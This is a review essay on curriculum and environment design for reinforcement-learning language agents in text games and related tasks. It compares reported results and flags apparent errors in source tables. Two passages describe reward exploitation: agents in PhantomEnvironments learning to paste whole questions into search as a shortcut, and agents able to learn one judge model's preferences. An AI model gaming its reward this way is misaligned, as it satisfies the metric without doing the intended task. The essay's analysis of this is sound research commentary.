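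Agents trained on the generated sequence also reached more speech goals than those trained on the oversampled one, even though generated quests give only the half of the speech reward that comes from the Dungeon Master.

The experiments don't fully separate the effect of more quests from the effect of rarer ones. In 2021, Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues found that both agents improved with more training quests, and that in reinforcement learning the scratch agent generally gained less from them. The 2022 results would fit that pattern even if the mix of verbs made no difference. Training an agent on generated quests in their natural, unbalanced mix would have tested this, but the published comparisons don't include such an agent.

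Some evidence suggests that the mix of quests matters. The generated pools all contain the same number of new quests, yet the adaptive agent improved by 2.9 points between *n* = 64 and *n* = 16. Its score then fell by 0.2 between *n* = 16 and *n* = 2, so if flatter pools help, flattening them past *n* = 16 seems to add no further benefit. The scratch agent's score changed by only half a point from *n* = 64 to *n* = 2.

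Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl also conclude that the adaptive agent benefits more from the generated curriculum. It gained 7.0 points and the scratch agent gained 5.2, but the scratch agent improved more relative to its starting score, by about half compared with about a quarter for the adaptive agent. They suggest that the adaptive encoder's larger capacity lets it learn representations that generalize, but the two encoders differ in both size and pre-training, so the comparison can't show which is responsible.

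### Random worlds

Agents trained on random worlds did far worse than agents with no curriculum. Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl attribute this to a loss of coherence, since a random world may put a desert right next to a swamp. They then varied the share of random quests in each pool. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of quests in the flattest pool (*n* = 2) whose noun was present in their world, according to the appendix's check.

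| Random quests in the pool | Both goals, adaptive | Both goals, scratch | Noun present, motivation | Noun present, goal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.3 | 15.5 | 91 | 94 |
| 20% | 36.9 | 14.3 | 17 | 17 |
| 40% | 33.0 | 10.9 | 60 | 36 |
| 60% | 29.3 | 9.3 | 31 | 31 |
| 80% | 26.9 | 6.2 | 18 | 28 |
| 100% | 20.7 | 1.7 | 30 | 14 |

Each increase in randomness reduced how often the agents achieved both goals. The first increase barely hurt the adaptive agent, and its act-goal score rose slightly, from 50.6% to 50.8%, the highest in the study. At 40% randomness, the adaptive agent did worse than with oversampling, and at 60% both agents fell below the baseline. A pipeline like this one can therefore produce some bad worlds and still help, but a poor pipeline gives worse results than none.

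In the 20% row, only 17% of quests are reported to pass the noun check, but this almost certainly doesn't show that agents learned just as well when five quests in six lacked the thing they were about. If four fifths of the quests came from the normal pipeline, where at least 91% pass, then at least 73% of the whole pool should pass, even if every random quest failed. The PDF and the web version of the paper both give 17%. Either the check covered something other than the whole pool, or the row contains an error. The pass rate also rises and falls as randomness increases, so it can't explain the steady decline in the agents' scores.

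The appendix also undermines the claim that random worlds are more diverse. In the flattest pool, the motivations for fully random worlds contain 314 different words, compared with 436 for generated worlds, and the goal actions contain 427, compared with 935. The number of different people and objects is almost the same. The random combinations may well be more varied, but the quests written for them are not. BART may have produced stock phrases when generating motivations for unusual combinations, such as a mermaid in a stable.

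Besides being incoherent, random worlds could hurt agents because many of their quests are probably impossible to complete, since most fully random quests fail the noun check. This can't be the whole explanation, because the speech reward doesn't depend on completing the quest, yet the scratch agent's speech goals fell from 11.8% to 2.4%. The Dungeon Master, which learned from sensible scenes, may give poor guidance in strange ones. Testing agents on worlds that are odd but completable would help separate the effect of incoherence from that of impossible quests.

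### Which quests improved

Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl designed the curriculum to stop agents from memorizing rare quests. The direct test would compare success on common and rare quest types before and after the curriculum, but they report only totals. The totals don't show whether the adaptive agent's 15 additional quests were mostly common types, such as hugging and getting things, or rare ones.

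The test set makes this harder to guess. It comes from the same crowdsourced data as the training quests, so it probably has the same imbalance, with few of its 211 quests belonging to any one rare type. An agent could double its success on several rare types and barely change its total. It could also gain 7 points by improving only on the common types, because the generated pools contain new examples of them too.

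In their conclusion, Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl say they aimed for balanced training data that matches the test data. If the test set is as skewed as the human quests, balancing the training pools makes them less like the test set. It would then be harder to attribute the improvement to better-matched data, but showing that agents had stopped memorizing the rare quest types would still require a score for each type.

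## Learning language through interaction, then and now

The LIGHT experiments grew out of a hypothesis about how machines should learn language. In *Situated Language Learning via Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2021) propose that agents that use language to achieve goals need interactivity and grounding in an environment. Interactivity means that the agent's words and actions change what happens next, and grounding means that words refer to things in a world the agent can examine and alter.

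Ammanabrolu and Riedl use *Zork*, a text game from the 1970s, as their example. A monster eats any player who enters the dark cellar without a lit lantern, and the game gives no points for picking up the lantern beforehand. A model trained on a fixed collection of text may learn that lanterns give light, but it never has to remember to bring one. They cite research on human learning for support, and recommend text games because they offer large, complicated worlds without the extra problems of vision and movement. The same paper argues that learning systems generalize from common cases and memorize rare ones, an argument that later motivated the 2022 curriculum.

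### Practice against copying

The main evidence from LIGHT comes from comparing reinforcement learning with behavioral cloning, in which a model learns to copy recorded human play without interacting with the game. Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues compared the two methods using five encoders that differed in their pre-training. The figures are percentages of test quests on which the agent reached both its act goal and its speech goal.

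| Encoder's pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Behavioral cloning |
|---|---|---|
| None (scratch) | 10.3 | 0.03 |
| Reddit and commonsense | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| LIGHT | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| All of these at once | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Reddit and commonsense first, then all (adaptive) | 30.3 | 14.7 |

Practice in the game doubled the adaptive encoder's score. Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues say that reinforcement learning did better than cloning for all the models, but their table shows cloning ahead for two of the five encoders. Both had trained on LIGHT data without the two-stage schedule.

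Even the adaptive result is hard to credit to interaction alone, because only the reinforcement learning agents were trained on the rewards that the test also measured. The cloned agents learned to predict what a person did next, and nothing in their training favored finishing the quest or ranking highly with the Dungeon Master. This isn't much of an objection for act goals, since everyone wants the agent to complete the quest, but it is more serious for speech goals, because an agent can learn the preferences of one scoring model. The paper gives only the combined score for cloning, so readers can't tell which kind of goal the cloned agents missed. A fairer test would have given the cloned agents some access to the reward, for example by training them only on the demonstrations that the Dungeon Master scored highest.

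The adaptive agent also got much of its skill with words from pre-training. The LIGHT results therefore suggest that interaction teaches a model to *use* language it has mostly learned elsewhere, which is a weaker claim than the original thesis.

 

### Small games as practice for larger ones

Language models have since made it possible to test the idea without fixed lists of commands. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that had to write every command themselves. Most of the experiments used TextWorld, which generates text games with a chosen number of rooms, objects and quest steps. In a typical small game, the player takes a keycard from a case, unlocks a chest, opens it and takes out a calendar.

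The smallest model trained on 5,000 generated games of one kind, then played 100 new games of another kind. The table gives the percentage it won.

| Practice games | Test: 8 rooms, 12 objects, 4 steps | Test: 4 rooms, 6 objects, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| 2 rooms, 3 objects, 4 steps | 27 | 12 |
| 2 rooms, 12 objects, 4 steps | 27 | 13 |
| 8 rooms, 3 objects, 4 steps | 51 | 21 |
| Equal mix of the previous two | 34 | 17 |
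| Same kind as the test | 51 | 59 |

Practice in two-room games raised success on the largest map from 3% to 27%, so some of what the model learned carried over. Adding rooms to the practice games helped more than adding objects, and eight-room games with few objects were as useful as practice on the test games themselves. But on longer quests, no set of four-step games brought the model above 21%, while practice on the longer quests themselves brought it to 59%.

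Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that "curriculum matters" and advise starting on simpler environments. But they trained each agent on a single kind of game or on a mixture, never on easy games first and then hard ones. A useful curriculum requires transfer from small games to large ones, but these results don't show that starting small works better than devoting all the training to the harder games.

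An experiment in ALFWorld, a simulated household, comes closer to the 2022 question about variety. Agents trained on 1,000 tasks that only involved picking things up and putting them somewhere succeeded on 63% of new tasks of that type. Agents trained on 1,000 tasks drawn from four other types, such as heating or cooling an object, succeeded on 82% of the new pick-and-place tasks. The other types also involve finding and moving objects, which probably explains much of the transfer, but the result fits the idea that varied practice discourages memorizing.

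### Is reinforcement learning essential?

Wang and Ammanabrolu also say that reinforcement learning "remains essential for generalization". They tested this by splitting a fixed budget between demonstrations for the model to copy and games for it to practice on, assuming that a demonstration costs ten times as much as a game. All training used small games with four-step quests. The harder games had twice as many rooms, objects and steps.

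| Demonstrations | Practice games | Small games won (%) | Harder games won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 (over budget) | 88 | 12 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 54 | 11 |
| 20 | 800 | 62 | 15 |
| 40 | 600 | 72 | 44 |
| 60 | 400 | 85 | 59 |
| 80 | 200 | 95 | 35 |
| 100 | 0 | 95 | 55 |

The table doesn't support Wang and Ammanabrolu's claim that the best mixture of demonstrations and practice is the sweet spot while demonstrations alone generalize poorly. Agents trained on that mixture won 59% of the harder games, compared with 55% for demonstrations alone and 12% for 5,000 practice games alone. The difference between the mixture and demonstrations alone is four games out of 100, with a standard error of about seven if the two results are treated as independent.

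The scores also vary too much for any single pair to mean much. Before any practice, models trained on 60, 80 and 100 demonstrations won 53%, 29% and 55% of the harder games. Practice raised the scores of the models with 60 and 80 demonstrations by six points each, lowered the score of the model with 40 by seven, and left the score of the model with 20 unchanged.

The comparison of effort is also debatable. TextWorld produces perfect solutions automatically, so these demonstrations took almost no effort to make, although human ones would take a lot. The model also read each demonstration once, while it went over its practice games for 100 rounds.

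Still, the 59% from direct practice on the harder games shows that reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations when the practice resembles the test. Earlier training can also hurt. Models that first copied ALFWorld solutions and then practiced in TextWorld quickly collapsed. Similarly, some kinds of pre-training made the 2021 LIGHT agents perform worse than no pre-training.

### Unit tests and model judges

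Wang and Ammanabrolu compared several sources of reward for training agents on software tasks. The agents fixed bugs and added features in real code, with 90 tasks for training and 25 for evaluation. The model scored 4% before training. Rewarding it only for passing every test raised the score to just 4.2%, because the agent almost never earned the reward. Rewarding it for the share of tests passed raised the score to 22%. When language models wrote the tests, the score was 7.2% with CodeRM-8B, a small model specialized in writing tests, and 9.3% with GPT-4.1.

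The graded reward was the most successful, but it had an advantage similar to the one in the 2021 comparison. It seems to have been the evaluation measure itself, since Wang and Ammanabrolu say that they report the share of tests passed on these tasks. With only 25 tasks, the gap between the two judges means little. The gap between either judge and the real tests is larger, and it makes sense that model-written tests would miss errors or require the wrong thing.

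In LIGHT, the game engine corresponds to the real tests in the software experiment, and the Dungeon Master corresponds to the model judge. The researchers had little alternative to a learned judge, because a program can check whether the knight has been hit but not whether a line of dialogue suits a dragon. In the software experiment, though, the real tests revealed the judges' weakness. In LIGHT, the Dungeon Master also scored the final test, with no outside check such as ratings by people.

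### Worlds built around their solutions

The LIGHT pipeline wrote a quest first and then looked for people and objects to fit it, which left some quests impossible to complete. Newer generators often start from the solution. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) presents RandomWorld, which generates software tools and tasks that require several of them. Each tool has typed inputs and outputs, such as a movie title or a price. RandomWorld chains two to eight tools whose types match, runs the chain to get the answer, and then has a language model describe the task. RandomWorld discards the task if a language model can't solve it from the description.

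Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller trained two models on 12,000 such tasks, either by reinforcement learning or by copying the solutions. They tested the models on generated tasks with 75 unfamiliar tools and on two outside benchmarks, ToolQA and NESTFUL. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model and training | New generated tools | ToolQA, easy | ToolQA, hard | NESTFUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
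| Llama, before | 48.3 | 23.6 | 1.5 | 16 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 72.1 | 25.1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Llama, copying | 85.5 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Qwen, before | 10.9 | 25.8 | 1.1 | 28 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 53.6 | 24.3 | 6.3 | 30 |
| Qwen, copying | 71.4 | 30.7 | 1.9 | 32 |

Copying clearly worked better than reinforcement learning on the generated tasks. On the outside benchmarks, reinforcement learning lowered Llama's scores less than copying did, but Qwen did better with copying on two of the three measures. The large gains on new generated tools mostly did not carry over to tasks that RandomWorld had not produced.

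In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) got much better transfer from simpler worlds. Their program, which uses no language model, invents a population, connects people at random as relatives and friends, and fills in a template article about each person. It then generates questions that follow up to seven of these links, such as who is the sister of a friend of someone's parent, and computes the answers by logic. The agents search the articles over several turns and earn reward for correct answers.

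After training on about 55,000 questions about fictional worlds, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters raised its average F1 on six benchmarks of real-world search questions from 25.5 to 48.4. Kabra and colleagues also trained models on the same number of questions about real Wikipedia articles. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on real data gave better results on three benchmarks that used the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia (56.7 against 52.2), but training on fictional data gave better results on newer benchmarks. One pair of benchmarks contains the same questions, with real names in one and invented names in the other. The untrained model scored 8 points higher with real names, presumably because it had memorized some of the facts. Training on Wikipedia widened this gap to 11 points, while training in fictional worlds closed it.

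These results may help explain why random worlds harmed the LIGHT agents. The social networks in PhantomEnvironments are also random, and the prose is monotonous, but the agent can find an answer to every question. Impossible quests are therefore a more likely cause of the harm in LIGHT than a lack of realism, although looking up relatives is very different from talking to a character.

Rules don't prevent agents from learning bad strategies, however. When Kabra and colleagues added descriptive conditions to the questions, such as a person's hobby, agents learned to paste the whole question into the search engine. A rare hobby led straight to the right article, so the agents stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real questions.

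### New tasks and new environments

LIGHT's test quests were new, but they took place in the same game with the same commands. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured how well training carries over to other environments. They trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments, including online shopping, web search and household chores, and tested them in all five. Scores in the training environment rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. In the other environments, they rose by only 3.3 and 3.4 points.

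Training in one environment sometimes lowered performance in another. The larger model's shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI, a grid world that lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on the list. LIGHT agents chose every command and utterance from a list, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would do without one.

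Xi and colleagues also compared training orders, which the LIGHT and TextWorld studies did not do. They split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the larger model solved them before training. Training from easy to hard beat training from hard to easy in nine of ten comparisons, by about two points on average. It was the best option overall in only five, since training on a mixture or on a single difficulty level sometimes did better. Its average lead over the mixture was just 0.6 points, and even that is uncertain because one of the mixture's overall scores is 92.0 while its scores on the easy and hard tasks were 97.7 and 97.2, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

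A fixed split also becomes outdated as the agent improves. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, address this by training a second language model to write the tasks. It produces a batch of related tasks, the agent attempts them, and the task writer earns

reward = exp(−β(*p* − 0.5)²)

where *p* is the share of tasks the agent solved and β sets how quickly the reward falls away from its peak at one half. Learnability peaks at the same point. The task writer learns only from batches with success rates between 40% and 60%, so its idea of a suitable task changes with the agent. *RLVE* (2025) uses a simpler rule across 400 hand-built environments, and raises the difficulty once the model does well at the current level. Both measure difficulty by performance, where the 2022 curriculum used the rarity of a verb.

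Neither Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller nor, more surprisingly, Wang and Ammanabrolu cite the 2022 paper, so its resemblance to these projects doesn't show that it influenced them.

### What the reward leaves out

All of these methods make agents better at whatever the task rewards. In LIGHT, agents earn the same reward for completing a quest to hit someone as for one to hug someone, and the curriculum gives them more practice at both. The filter on offensive lines limits only what agents can say.

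In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) took up this problem in 25 other text games, whose source code contains labels for harmful and helpful actions. Their agent, GALAD, relies on Delphi, a large model trained on people's judgments of everyday conduct. Delphi was too slow to run at every step, so they used it to train a much smaller model that proposes commands. The higher the probability Delphi gave that an example command was bad, the less weight that command had in training. The agent then learned to play by choosing among the smaller model's proposals.

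Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues report 25% less harmful behavior than the best earlier method. That matches the fall in harm *relative to progress through the game*, from 0.44 to 0.33. The average harm score fell by about 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26. No agent got far in the game, but GALAD got slightly further than the others, earning 3.8% of the available points against 3.6% for the next best.

Changing the proposals worked better than changing the reward. When the researchers instead subtracted a penalty for bad conduct from the reward, using a smaller judge, harm was higher at 1.53 and progress fell to 2.5%. The labels are uncertain, since crowdworkers who saw the actions in context agreed with the labels on whether an action was good or bad only 67% of the time.

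GALAD suits games in which harm is a side effect, such as breaking into a house on the way to a treasure. In a LIGHT quest to hit the knight, harm is the goal, so an agent that never considered hitting anyone would fail. Someone would still have to decide whether a dragon in a story should be allowed to succeed at such a quest.
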